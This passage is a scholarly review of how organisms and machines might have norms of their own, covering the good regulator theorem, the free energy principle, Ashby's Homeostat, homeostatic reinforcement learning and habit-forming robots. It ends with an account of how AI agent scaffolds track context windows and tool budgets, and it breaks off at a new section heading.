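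The third model is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system devised by Terrence Deacon. Its molecules speed up one another's production and create enough of a by-product for it to assemble into a shell, as the coat of a virus does. The shell keeps the reacting molecules together, and if it breaks, the reactions can start again and produce a new one. The autogen is therefore a better candidate for an individual than the tree, but it only holds itself together and, while intact, does not move from worse conditions to better ones.

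*The Challenge of Normativity* ends with two conditions for minimal norm-following. First, a tendency of the processes that make up an individual must approximate the individual's normative field. Second, the individual's own processes must direct that tendency. None of the three models clearly meets both conditions.

Whether *E. coli*'s swimming meets the second condition depends on what "direct" means. The bacterium builds its own receptors and flagella, so in a weak sense its self-production directs its swimming even when it swims toward a useless chemical. If that is enough, blind norm-following meets the condition. On a stricter reading, the organism's current state must affect its response. Most receptor-based swimming may then fail, while energy taxis looks like a good candidate. The stricter reading fits the paper's requirement that the organism respond to better and worse in the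 present.

### Does every good regulator have a model?

An organism may not need an inner model of its surroundings to stay alive. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that perform their tasks without any apparent model. Earlier, in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," Roger Conant and Ashby had published a theorem that seemed to prove that a model was necessary.

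Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby proved less than they claimed in their title, because their result covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but to do so they change what it means to have a model.

They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance. At each step, the agent's state *x* determines its action. The environment's state *y* then changes in a way that depends on the action, and the agent receives a sensor reading, which changes *x*. An observer chooses a good set *G*, containing all the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set *R* of such pairs that meets three requirements:

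1. *R* contains at least one pair.
2. Every pair in *R* is also in *G*.
3. Once the agent and environment are in *R*, they never leave it.

So a good regulator doesn't have to succeed from every starting point. From *R*, the observer can work out a "belief" for each state of the agent:

*ψ*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}

When the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in *ψ*(*x*).

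Suppose, for example, that a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 22 °C and on when it falls to 20 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The observer counts anything from 19 °C to 25 °C as success. One possible *R* contains the four combinations of heater state and room temperature in the first two columns below.

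| Heater | Room now | Room after one step | Heater after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | On |
| On | 21 °C | 22 °C | Off |
| Off | 22 °C | 21 °C | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | On |

Each combination leads to another in the table, so the room never leaves the good range. The thermostat's "belief" is that the room is at 20 or 21 °C while the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 °C while it is off.

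Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently with the evidence. Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 21 °C. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 21 °C. The thermostat stays in its "on" state, which stands for 20 or 21 °C, so it loses some information but does not rule out the true temperature. Under the theorem, an agent can lose information in this way as long as it never excludes a state that the evidence leaves open.

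The same theorem applies to an organism that regulates itself, because *G* contains pairs (*x*, *y*). The observer puts a condition on *y*, the temperature of the room, for a thermostat, and on *x*, the state of the body, for an animal that keeps its own temperature steady. In both cases the beliefs are about the environment. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that any system that regulates itself well has a model of its surroundings, and they see a possible link with sense-making.

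The theorem requires so little of a model that it shows neither that self-monitoring is unnecessary nor that every organism already does something equivalent. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and "succeeds" by staying where it is. By their definition it too has a belief, though the belief never changes. They call such models trivial and contrast them with those of a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in.

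Beliefs that vary with an agent's state can also be unlike anything we would normally call monitoring. Suppose a version of Barandiaran and Egbert's cell sits still, has a constant food supply and changes in small time steps, and the observer counts it as a success as long as *A* stays above 0.1. A cell with *A* = 3 will survive if *F* is at least about 1.12, while one with *A* = 1.5 needs about 1.56. If the observer chooses the largest possible *R*, each cell's belief is just what would have to be true for it to survive. The cell nearer to starving therefore "believes" food is more plentiful, though it need not have found any more.

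The observer also has to choose the agent, the good set and *R*, and Virgo and colleagues stress that a different observer might attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system. Enactive theorists will want to know whether an organism has a good set that nobody chose. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could formalise this by letting *G* contain all the states in which the system still exists. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul worked out something very similar for the glider. Even if others could do the same for a cell, the theorem would still hold whether or not the cell monitored itself.

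### Keeping to expected states

Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to understand the free energy principle, though they do not know whether the two are related in any precise way. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the principle first for brains and later for living things in general. According to the principle, an organism persists by keeping to the states expected for its kind, such as being in water for a fish.

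The mathematics starts from how probable each sensory state *s* is for the organism. The surprise of a state is −ln *p*(*s*), so a state with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. (This has nothing to do with feeling surprised.) To calculate its surprise directly, an organism would have to take into account every possible cause of what it senses. Friston therefore uses a quantity that depends only on the organism's sensory and internal states:

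free energy = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

*D* measures how far the organism's internal estimate of the causes of *s* is from the best possible estimate. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps its surprise low. It can do this by changing its internal states to fit the world better, or by acting to change what it senses, which Friston calls active inference. For example, eating when hungry prevents blood sugar from reaching an unexpected level.

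The principle applies to far more than organisms. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other through the beam until they swing in step, and a modeller can describe each as inferring how the other moves. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, accept this and call it "mere" active inference. They agree that it is only a description, and that a pendulum cannot do anything to change its relation to its surroundings.

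They distinguish it from adaptive active inference, in which a system chooses between sequences of actions according to their expected free energy. A sequence scores well if it is likely to bring the system what it prefers (instrumental value) or to reduce its uncertainty about the world (epistemic value). A system that weighs both will sometimes explore, which raises its free energy for a while but may lead to a better outcome later.

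Their main example is a simulation of bacterial chemotaxis by Tschantz and colleagues, in which the agent chose between running and tumbling by expected free energy. It tumbled when it expected little from running, and so learned what tumbling does. As it learned, it had less information to gain from tumbling, and it went back to running once running was worth more. The agent managed at least some chemotaxis.

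Kiverstein and colleagues argue that this agent is adaptive because the *change* in its free energy indicates how well it is doing. A rise signals a possible threat, a fall signals that things are going well, and the agent alters its behaviour accordingly. This is the best argument for their view, because Di Paolo required a system to distinguish between tendencies and act on the difference, and a system could use this single measurable quantity to do so.

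But the agent's free energy is a proxy as well. It measures how closely the agent's readings match the ones it prefers, and this agent prefers rising concentrations. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not model biological autonomy, so the agent has no metabolism that could fail. If it climbed a gradient of one of Adler's useless chemicals, its free energy could fall just as it would near food. The agent monitors an internal measure of success, but that measure does not depend on what is good or bad for its survival.

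Another, more general difficulty is that an expected state is not necessarily a good one. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, whom Barandiaran and Egbert discuss as a forerunner of their approach, denied that illness is a departure from a statistical average. Someone with a chronic disease may spend most of their life in pain, which makes pain probable for them but not good. A defender of the free energy principle can answer that the relevant probabilities are those for a healthy organism of that kind. But this answer requires a separate account of what makes an organism healthy, since the probabilities don't provide one. Kiverstein and colleagues concede something close to this when they write that the principle needs enactive theory to explain how anything comes to matter to a system.

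### Can a steady state have a history?

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) reject the proposed alliance mainly because of how the free energy principle treats time, an objection that Kiverstein and colleagues set out in order to answer. The principle describes an organism as a system that tends towards a steady state. Its variables keep changing, but the probability of finding it in each state stays the same, and after a disturbance it returns to its usual range. Such a system eventually retains no trace of what has happened to it.

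Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that organisms do not work by returning to a usual range of states. A caterpillar does not do so when it becomes a butterfly, and an embryo does not revisit its earlier stages. They see adaptive acts as smaller transitions of this kind. An organism moving towards danger changes how it works, and what it can do afterwards depends on the changes it has already been through. Learning to swim, for example, changes which situations are dangerous for a person.

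Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity involves such transitions and depends on history, but they reply that the conflict comes from thinking about pendulums. A system that balances exploring with getting what it prefers cannot settle into one pattern. It needs what they call metastable dynamics, in which its parts repeatedly fall into a common pattern and break away again. Such a system moves between patterns without an outside push and learns as it goes. Averaged over a long period, it may still appear to keep returning to a fixed set of states.

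This reply works well for skills and habits, since people move back and forth between familiar patterns while slowly changing them. It works less well for metamorphosis, in which an organism acquires states that were not possible before, rather than moving around within a fixed range. An average over a butterfly's whole life would include the caterpillar stage, but it would not explain why that stage comes first and never returns.

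Critics also object to how the principle draws the line between an organism and its surroundings. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables. Once someone knows their values, they can learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Raja and colleagues point out that a cell makes its own membrane, whereas a system's internal states do not make its Markov blanket. Nave adds that a modeller must know how an organism is organised before deciding where to put the blanket.

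Kiverstein and colleagues answer that each process inside an organism could have its own blanket. One process enables another if its activity keeps the other within its expected states, and a network of processes that all enable one another would sustain itself. This captures the mutual dependence in autopoiesis but not yet the production of parts, because a process can keep another within its expected states without making its components. They sketch the idea informally and leave the formal models to future research.

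Aguilera and colleagues raise a more technical problem. They examined a class of simple linear systems and found that the principle's equations apply only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. The enactive definition of agency requires an asymmetry, since it is the agent that has to modulate the coupling.

In response, Kiverstein and colleagues accuse these critics of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that a system must have every property of a model that represents it. They regard Markov blankets and steady states as deliberate simplifications, which a real organism can violate from moment to moment while conforming to them on average. Scientists often use such simplifications. Physicists can ignore friction and still predict a planet's orbit very accurately, but they could not explain how brakes work that way. Similarly, a model of adaptivity has to explain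 the momentary asymmetry that these equations leave out. Kiverstein and colleagues think that models of metastable systems could capture this asymmetry, though in 2022 they knew of nobody who had built such a model.

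## Can a machine be given a viability boundary of its own?

A simulated bacterium that steers by its free energy loses nothing if it ends up in the wrong place. Other researchers have tried to give machines limits they must stay within, and the earliest well-known attempt predates the theory of autopoiesis.

### Ashby's Homeostat

Ashby built the Homeostat in 1948 to show how a system could keep its essential variables within limits without anyone telling it how. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. The further a magnet swung, the more current its unit sent to the others, pushing their magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the four magnets either settled near the centre or drove one another to the ends of their travel.

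The position of each magnet represented an essential variable. As long as it stayed within set limits, the unit's connections did not change. When it crossed a limit, a switch stepped to the next of its 25 positions, which gave the connections new values that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnets returned to the centre. Four such switches allow 390,625 combinations, and Ashby did not have to know which would work.

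In one demonstration, Ashby reversed a connection between two units that had been holding each other steady. Any small swing now grew, because each magnet's movement came back to it as a push in the same direction. Eventually a magnet crossed its limit, and the switch changed the settings until one compensated for the reversal and the pair became steady again. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It has a fast loop, in which the magnets act on one another, and a slow loop that rewires the fast one whenever an essential variable goes out of bounds.

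The Homeostat responds too late to count as adaptive under Di Paolo's definition. Nothing in it changes until a magnet has crossed its limit, so it does not distinguish a magnet that is moving outwards from one that is coming back. Moving the limits inwards would not make a crossing a warning of danger, because no magnet position endangers the Homeostat. A magnet can rest at the end of its travel for hours and still work perfectly once the switch reaches a good setting.

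As Ashby recognised, random search also takes far too long in a large system. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, each with an even chance of being right after a random change. The machine needs about 10<sup>30</sup> tries on average if all the parts must be right at once, but about eight if each part can keep a good setting while the others go on searching. Pitonakova's later simulated agent, whose artificial neurons and hormone glands reconfigure themselves, still uses Ashby's random search but makes only small changes to their connections.

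### Robots with reversed vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot that moves towards lights. A small artificial neural network connected the robot's light sensors to its motors. Each neuron had a band of acceptable activity. While a neuron's activity stayed within its band, its connections stayed fixed. When its activity left the band, they began to change by rules that depended on local activity. So a disturbance changed the network's connections only where it had pushed neurons out of their bands.

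Di Paolo used simulated evolution, rather than hand design, to select robots that could approach a long series of lights while keeping their neurons inside their bands. He then swapped the robots' left and right vision, which evolution had not prepared them for, and they could no longer reach the lights. In most cases the swap also drove neurons out of their bands, so the connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

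No part of the robot detects that it is missing the lights. Its connections change because neurons are outside their bands, and they stop changing when the neurons return. This restores the old behaviour only if approaching lights goes together with stable neural activity. Di Paolo had selected for both at once, but the link need not hold in every new situation. A robot's neurons could in principle return to their bands while it drove in circles, and if they never left their bands after the swap, its connections would not change at all. Di Paolo called his results promising but preliminary, and said that the model left a series of questions unsolved.

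Iizuka and Di Paolo later gave a simulated agent two separate regions of stable neural activity and used them to model preference. They hold that a preference both constrains and is shaped by what the agent does, and that no part of the agent stores it. This makes the agent's past matter in a way that a single fixed band does not, but the modellers still provided both regions.

### Reward as a return to a set point

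In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. Usually the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the state of the body instead. They started with a set point, an ideal level for each regulated variable, and defined an animal's drive as its distance from all its set points together:

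*D* = (∑ |*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*i*</sub>|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the current level of a variable and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its set point, while *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome is the resulting fall in drive, so an outcome that increases drive has a negative reward.

With a single variable, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 make the drive equal to the squared distance. The same 10 units of food then have very different values:

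| State before eating | State after eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units short | 30 units short | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 10 units short | At the set point | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| At the set point | 10 units over | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Food is most rewarding to the hungriest animal, and a full animal does better to stop eating. The reward also depends on the animal's other needs. If an animal that is 10 units short of food is also 40 units short of water, the same meal gives it a reward of only about 3, because thirst accounts for nearly all of its drive. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain why one strong need suppresses interest in satisfying another.

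Keramati and Gutkin also proved that maximising reward and minimising deviation from the set point are equivalent if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Suppose an animal 10 units short can return to its set point directly, or first let its deficit grow to 40. The direct route yields 100. The detour yields −1,500 and then 1,600, which also totals 100. If each step's reward counts for only 90 per cent of the one before, the detour totals −60, and the animal will avoid it. They point out that without this discounting, a learner would be indifferent between a safe route and one that threatened its survival.

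A learner of this kind can act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to prepare for the cold. In a simulation of this experiment, the agent learned the same response because preparing kept its temperature closer to the set point overall. The agent comes closer to Di Paolo's definition than the Homeostat does because it responds to a sign of where its temperature is heading.

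The sign may be wrong, as it was for Adler's bacteria. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste how much a meal will reduce their drive, and in their model the reward depends on this estimate. This explains why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, and why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but supplies no energy. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only if the estimates are right on average.

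### A set point is not a boundary

A set point only ranks states by their distance from it and, unlike a viability boundary, doesn't separate survival from death. If an animal dies at a deficit of 50, its squared drive rises from 2,401 at a deficit of 49 to 2,601 at 51, with no jump at the lethal deficit.

Staying close to a set point and staying alive can require opposite actions. Suppose one way of life keeps an animal constantly 30 units short of food, and another keeps it exactly at its set point but carries a 1 per cent chance each day of a fatal deficit of 60. The average squared distance from the set point is 900 for the first and 36 for the second. A learner that minimised this distance would choose the second and live for about a hundred days on average, even though the first is safe, if uncomfortable.

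Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their agents would avoid dangerously extreme states without visiting them, since an animal can't learn that a lethal temperature is bad by trying it. Each agent started 30 units from the set point and could raise or lower its internal state by one unit per step, without knowing which direction was better. A long run of steps away from the set point is unlikely even at first, and each such step brings a punishment that makes the next one less likely. One agent took a million steps and never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

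The agents did this because the set point attracted them. With a lethal limit at 50, they would have behaved the same way until they crossed it. At least one of the 100,000 went past 50, and it was able to turn round and go back because the simulation had no lethal limit.

So far, the work consists of a mathematical theory and simulations, some of which reproduce results from animal experiments. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the method to long-term eating, using an agent whose environment includes the dynamics of its own body. The method is also central to a 2026 proposal for machines that regulate themselves.

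### The interoceptive machine framework

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) reviews ways of giving machines something that works like it and proposes how to combine them. The internal variables might include energy, heat, motor strain or uncertainty. The paper distinguishes variables that affect what the machine does from passive telemetry, which only reports on the machine. A battery gauge that nothing in the robot responds to would be telemetry.

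The framework has three parts. The homeostatic part keeps internal variables within their ranges, the allostatic part anticipates trouble and re-evaluates plans, and the enactive part gathers information by acting on the surroundings. Candia-Rivera also sets four testable requirements: the machine must estimate its own internal state, keep that state within bounds when something disturbs it, change how it learns or explores as its uncertainty changes, and adjust its goals when its internal state deviates.

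Unlike Keramati and Gutkin, he gives each variable a preferred range in place of a single ideal value, and the penalty can be harsher on one side of the range than the other. That suits a body for which overheating is more dangerous than cooling. The machine's total reward is then

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> − *λc*

where *r*<sub>task</sub> is the reward for doing its job, *c* is the cost of leaving the preferred ranges and *λ* sets how much that cost matters. Candia-Rivera hopes that this may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal instability. The formula does not ensure it. With *λ* = 1, a machine that does 50 points of damage to itself for a task worth 60 comes out 10 points ahead. To rule out such trades, a designer would have to make the cost grow without limit near the boundary or forbid those actions altogether.

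The internal state can also change how boldly the machine acts. At a normal setting, a machine choosing between actions with expected values of 2 and 1 might pick the better one 73 per cent of the time. Halving a quantity called the temperature raises this figure to 88 per cent, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 62 per cent. A machine in trouble could therefore become more cautious or explore more widely. Candia-Rivera finds biological precedents for both, so the designer has to choose.

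Robots that monitor their energy and adjust their movements to save it already exist, but the complete framework is still a proposal. Candia-Rivera denies that artificial systems have any existential concern, and uses "meaning" only to refer to how a machine's internal variables connect situations with actions.

### Bodies that can come to harm

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that a robot would have a reason to care about what it did only if its body could come to harm. Most robots have hard shells and don't need to notice small knocks. Man and Damasio suggested using soft materials, which can tear and puncture but can also carry sensors throughout the body, so that the robot could detect damage as it happened and act to limit it. They expected such machines to behave more intelligently in unfamiliar places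 and to have something equivalent to feelings. The materials and sensors were already being developed, but a machine that combined them was still only an idea.

A soft robot would at least have a boundary that mattered, since a bad enough tear would stop it working. This makes it vulnerable but not precarious in the enactive sense, because it would stay much as it was if someone switched it off and stored it.

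In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that putting an artificial system in a body and letting it act on its surroundings was not enough to make anything matter to it. They proposed two further design principles. The system has to generate its own identity as a distinct system, and it has to regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint. These correspond to self-production (or something like it) and adaptivity, the two things Di Paolo thought sense-making required.

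Froese and Ziemke did not present a robot that met the two principles. The first is especially awkward for an engineer because it requires the system to generate its own identity, which the engineer therefore cannot build in. Froese and Ziemke thought engineers would have to set up conditions in which such a system could form by itself.

### Whose limits are they?

The same objection applies to most of these machines. The designer chose which variables matter and how far they may vary, and crossing the limits destroys nothing. Ashby chose the values at which the Homeostat's switches would start to step. Di Paolo set the bands for his model neurons. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution could have fixed an animal's set points and the shape of its drive, but in a machine the programmer sets them.

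The problem with the machines is that their limits are independent of the processes that sustain them, whoever chose those limits. The fact that a designer chose them is a weaker objection than it sounds. If biologists one day assembled a living cell from chemicals, they would have chosen the chemicals, but the highest temperature the cell could survive would follow from how it kept itself going, and they could not move that limit without changing the chemistry. In Di Paolo's robots, someone could widen the neurons' bands by editing a number, and everything that keeps the robot in existence would stay the same.

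This independence also explains why a crossing has so little effect. When a neuron leaves its band, the program changes some connections because the designer programmed it to, but the neuron does not begin to fall apart. Man and Damasio's soft robot would come closer to having a boundary of its own, since the point at which its skin tears is a physical property of the skin. But the skin and the rest of the robot do not produce each other.

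The objection may not matter to an engineer, because a robot that stays charged and avoids damage is useful whether or not staying charged is good for the robot itself. But it is serious for anyone who hopes to build a sense-maker. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, which describes a habit-based robot controller, starts from this objection. Citing Froese and Ziemke, the paper argues that researchers must do more than imitate intelligent behaviour under norms imposed from outside, and must also ask why a system generates its own norms.

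### Norms without metabolism

Even in living things, many norms have little to do with staying alive. This is the best reply to the objection that every norm must come from metabolism, which would mean that a machine had to be chemically alive, or nearly so, to have one.

Di Paolo's examples include people who wear goggles that distort what they see. When the goggles reverse left and right, a wearer reaches for a cup and misses. The miss does not threaten the wearer's metabolism, but it is still a failure from the wearer's own perspective. Over days of practice, the wearer regains a way of moving that works, which then fails for a while when the goggles come off. The standard for a successful reach therefore depends on how the person has come to move and is not determined by the body's need for food and warmth.

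Compulsive habits are a clearer example, because they can persist even when they harm the body. Smoking damages the lungs, yet the habit keeps creating situations in which the smoker will light up again. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks whether habits might count as forms of identity beyond that of the organism, and he reconsiders the robots with distorted vision in this light. If they do, each habit would have its own condition for continuing, and a person could maintain it at the body's expense.

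*Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* describes how such a norm could guide behaviour. On the enactive view, a habit prompts its own repetition, and repetition sustains the habit. When several ways of reaching a goal are equally effective, a person will often prefer the familiar one because it is comfortable, and this preference helps preserve the habit.

A sceptic can answer that these examples all come from living people, whose habits depend on brains that need sugar and oxygen. The examples show that a living thing can acquire norms beyond survival, but not that something without a metabolism can have any norms. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency leaves that possibility open, and a model by two of the researchers who had studied the simulated cell gives a more detailed idea of what such a norm would need.

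### Habits that persist by being enacted

*Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) compares a habit to a path across a field. People walk where the grass is thin, and walking keeps it thin. If they stop, the grass grows back. In the model, a robot's past behaviour leaves a similar track that guides what the robot does next.

The track runs through an abstract space in which each point is one combination of readings from all the robot's sensors and motors. As the robot moves, the program leaves nodes at the points its state passes through, and each node records how the sensors and motors were changing there. When the robot's state later comes near a node, the node pushes the motors to change as they did before and draws the state towards familiar states. The program averages the effects of all the nodes, giving more influence to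 nearby nodes and those with more weight.

The weight *w* of each node changes over time:

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*d*

where *d* is 1 when the robot's state is exactly at the node and falls quickly towards 0 with distance. A node that the robot never revisits loses one unit of weight per unit of time, and the equations imply that a new node's influence halves after about 440 units. A node gains 9 units of weight per unit of time while the robot is exactly there, so it can hold its own if the robot spends a tenth of its time at that point. Where old nodes have faded enough, the program adds fresh ones as the robot passes through. A habit can therefore outlast the nodes it started with, rather as a cell outlasts its molecules.

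In Egbert and Barandiaran's simplest experiment, the robot had one motor and one light sensor and moved along a line with a light on it. For 20 time units, a training program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. The nodes then took over, and the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same distance and pace. When they moved it back to its starting place, it soon returned to the same pattern.

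In separate runs, Egbert and Barandiaran trained a second robot, which had two wheels and two light sensors, to approach a light directly, weave towards it or avoid it. After 100 units of training, they let the robot's nodes control it and moved it to a random place every 50 units. In each run, the robot kept its way of moving for longer than the training nodes could have lasted without reinforcement. The behaviour kept leading the robot back through the states that sustained that behaviour.

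Egbert and Barandiaran gave the last robot 5,000 nodes along random tracks instead of training it. After repeatedly placing it at random points, they watched what behavior it settled into. Sorting the paths by eye, they found five kinds, including one in which the robot circled the light in a square with rounded corners. All five kept this robot within a limited range of distances from the light, though robots with other random nodes formed habits that kept them away from it. Some habits did not last. In one case, a robot turned in tight loops that brought it a little closer to the light each time, until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement.

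### Could a habit be the machine's own?

These habits meet both parts of the objection better than a programmed limit does. Egbert and Barandiaran chose the rate at which nodes fade, the robot's body and the arena, but they did not choose the rounded square or decide how large a disturbance it could survive. Both follow from the nodes, the body and the light together. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* describes a later model of the same kind, in which the type of sensor affected which habits could form. Robots that shared a sense had more similar habits than robots that did not. So a designer narrows the range of possible habits without picking one.

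Crossing the boundary also destroys the habit. If an obstacle keeps the robot from enacting it for long enough, the nodes fade. Egbert and Barandiaran stress that the habit includes the repeated behaviour and the surroundings that make that behaviour possible, as well as the nodes.

It is less clear that the habits are adaptive in Di Paolo's sense. The pull towards familiar states corrects small departures, but nothing in the robot detects that a habit is fading, and the robot does not do more to revive a habit that is close to disappearing. By the definitions in this literature, the habits are therefore robust, like the vesicle that closes its own gaps. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that some habits could be more adaptive than others, and could even change their own organisation to persist, but they left this for future work.

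Another doubt is whether self-reinforcement is enough to give a robot's habit a norm. A river cuts a channel, and the channel guides the water that deepens it, yet few people would say that the river has a norm of staying in its channel. Egbert and Barandiaran use this comparison themselves to explain how their model works. An enactivist therefore has to identify something other than self-reinforcement that the robot's habit has and the river lacks.

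In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for the answer in the relations between habits. A person, unlike a river, has many ways of acting that depend on one another and on the goals they serve. One of them fails when it no longer fits with the rest. Their main example is a well-known error that infants make. A baby who has several times found a toy under cover A will often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy under cover B. The old way of reaching is intact and still meets its own condition for continuing. Barandiaran and Rama see the error as a breakdown in coordination between the baby's goals and its ways of acting.

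On this account, a norm could belong to a machine as a whole only if the machine had a network of interdependent habits. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether genuine agency requires only a single habit or a self-regulating "ecology" of them. They note that habits might compete or help one another to persist, and that preventing one may allow another to form. In their simulations, though, the robot's existence does not depend on its habits. If they all faded, the same robot would remain and could acquire new ones.

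The fading is also artificial. The nodes decay because the computer reduces their weights, whereas a cell decays unless it works to prevent it. Pausing the program preserves every habit, and deleting the −1 from the equation would stop the nodes from losing weight. This may be true of any simulation, and a physical robot might store its habits in a material that wore away unless the robot's own activity renewed it. No edit to a program could then save them. But Egbert and Barandiaran's robot existed only in simulation. Their model shows how a pattern of behaviour could maintain itself, but the pattern is precarious because they programmed the decay.

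## How do AI agents keep track of budgets, errors and context limits?

Researchers built most of the machines described so far to study self-regulation, whereas companies build AI agents to do jobs such as writing software or searching the web. A long job can use up an agent's money, its allowance of searches or the space it has for text, so developers have tried several ways of helping agents cope with these limits.

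### A language model in a loop

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the output as the text that the training data make most likely. After this initial training, developers train the model further, for instance to follow instructions and use tools.

On its own, a model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. An agent that repairs computer programs works roughly like this:

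1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer.
2. The model produces text in a set format, naming a tool and what to do with it.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text so far.
4. The scaffold sends all of this back to the model, which produces the next step.
5. The loop ends when the model gives an answer without calling a tool, or when the scaffold reaches a limit that the developer has set.

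The model can use earlier steps only because the scaffold resends them each time, so the text keeps growing. All of it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the limit covers the instructions, the tool descriptions, every message and tool result, and the model's output, including any reasoning it writes before answering. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with its coding agent, the agent's hidden instructions take up 4,200 of 200,000 tokens before the user types anything.

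Most recent Claude models have a context window of a million tokens. Even within that window, models become less accurate and miss more of the text as it gets longer, an effect developers call context rot. Anthropic's server rejects a request if the text is already too long when the scaffold sends it, and cuts the answer off if the model reaches the limit partway through. Neither event damages the model, and the scaffold can send a shorter text and carry on.

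### Showing the model how much is left

Without a token count, a model can only estimate how much of its context window remains. Anthropic's server therefore inserts a count into the text that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 process. It gives the total at the start and an update after each tool call, for example that 35,000 of 200,000 tokens have been used and 165,000 remain.

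Newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, do not receive these updates. For them, a developer can set a token budget for one job, and the server shows the model a countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a model with 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems. It uses 5,000 on reasoning and a first command, which leaves 95,000. The command returns 2,800 tokens of results, and the model uses 4,000 more on its next step, which leaves 88,200. Another 1,200 tokens of results and a 6,000-token final report leave 81,000. The scaffold resends the earlier text with each request, but the server counts each token against the budget only once.

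The server tracks the budget here, and the model is supposed to adjust its work to fit. The budget is only advisory, so the model may overrun it to finish an action. To make sure the model stops, the developer has to set a separate limit on each request, which the server enforces by cutting the model off.

The countdown can also be wrong when a developer's software shortens the history. The server has no record of the removed tokens, so the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the developer supplies the correct remainder. If the model had spent 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, for example, that remainder would be 83,000.

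Anthropic says that Claude uses the countdown to pace itself and to finish by summing up its findings, but gives no measurements. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Google and two universities, measured the effect of a similar signal in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. They gave agents hard research questions and allowed them up to 100 uses each of a search tool and a tool for reading web pages. In one version, the scaffold added a note after every tool result showing how many uses the agent had made and how many remained. The models had no extra training for this.

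Liu and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions, and average accuracy rose in all nine cases, by between 1 and 2.6 percentage points. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. The gains are small, and some are no larger than the variation between the three averaged runs.

Without the note, the agents used little of their allowance. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30 uses of each tool to 100, its average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agents often stopped with most of their budget left because they had settled on an answer or seemed to be stuck. With the note and a limit of only 10 uses, the model scored 12.8 per cent, about the same as without the note at a limit of 100, and each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9.

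Besides the note, the scaffold gave the model advice at the start on how to use its tools when the budget was high or low. So the experiment shows that the count and advice together helped, but not how much the count would have helped by itself.

### Estimating how much a task still needs

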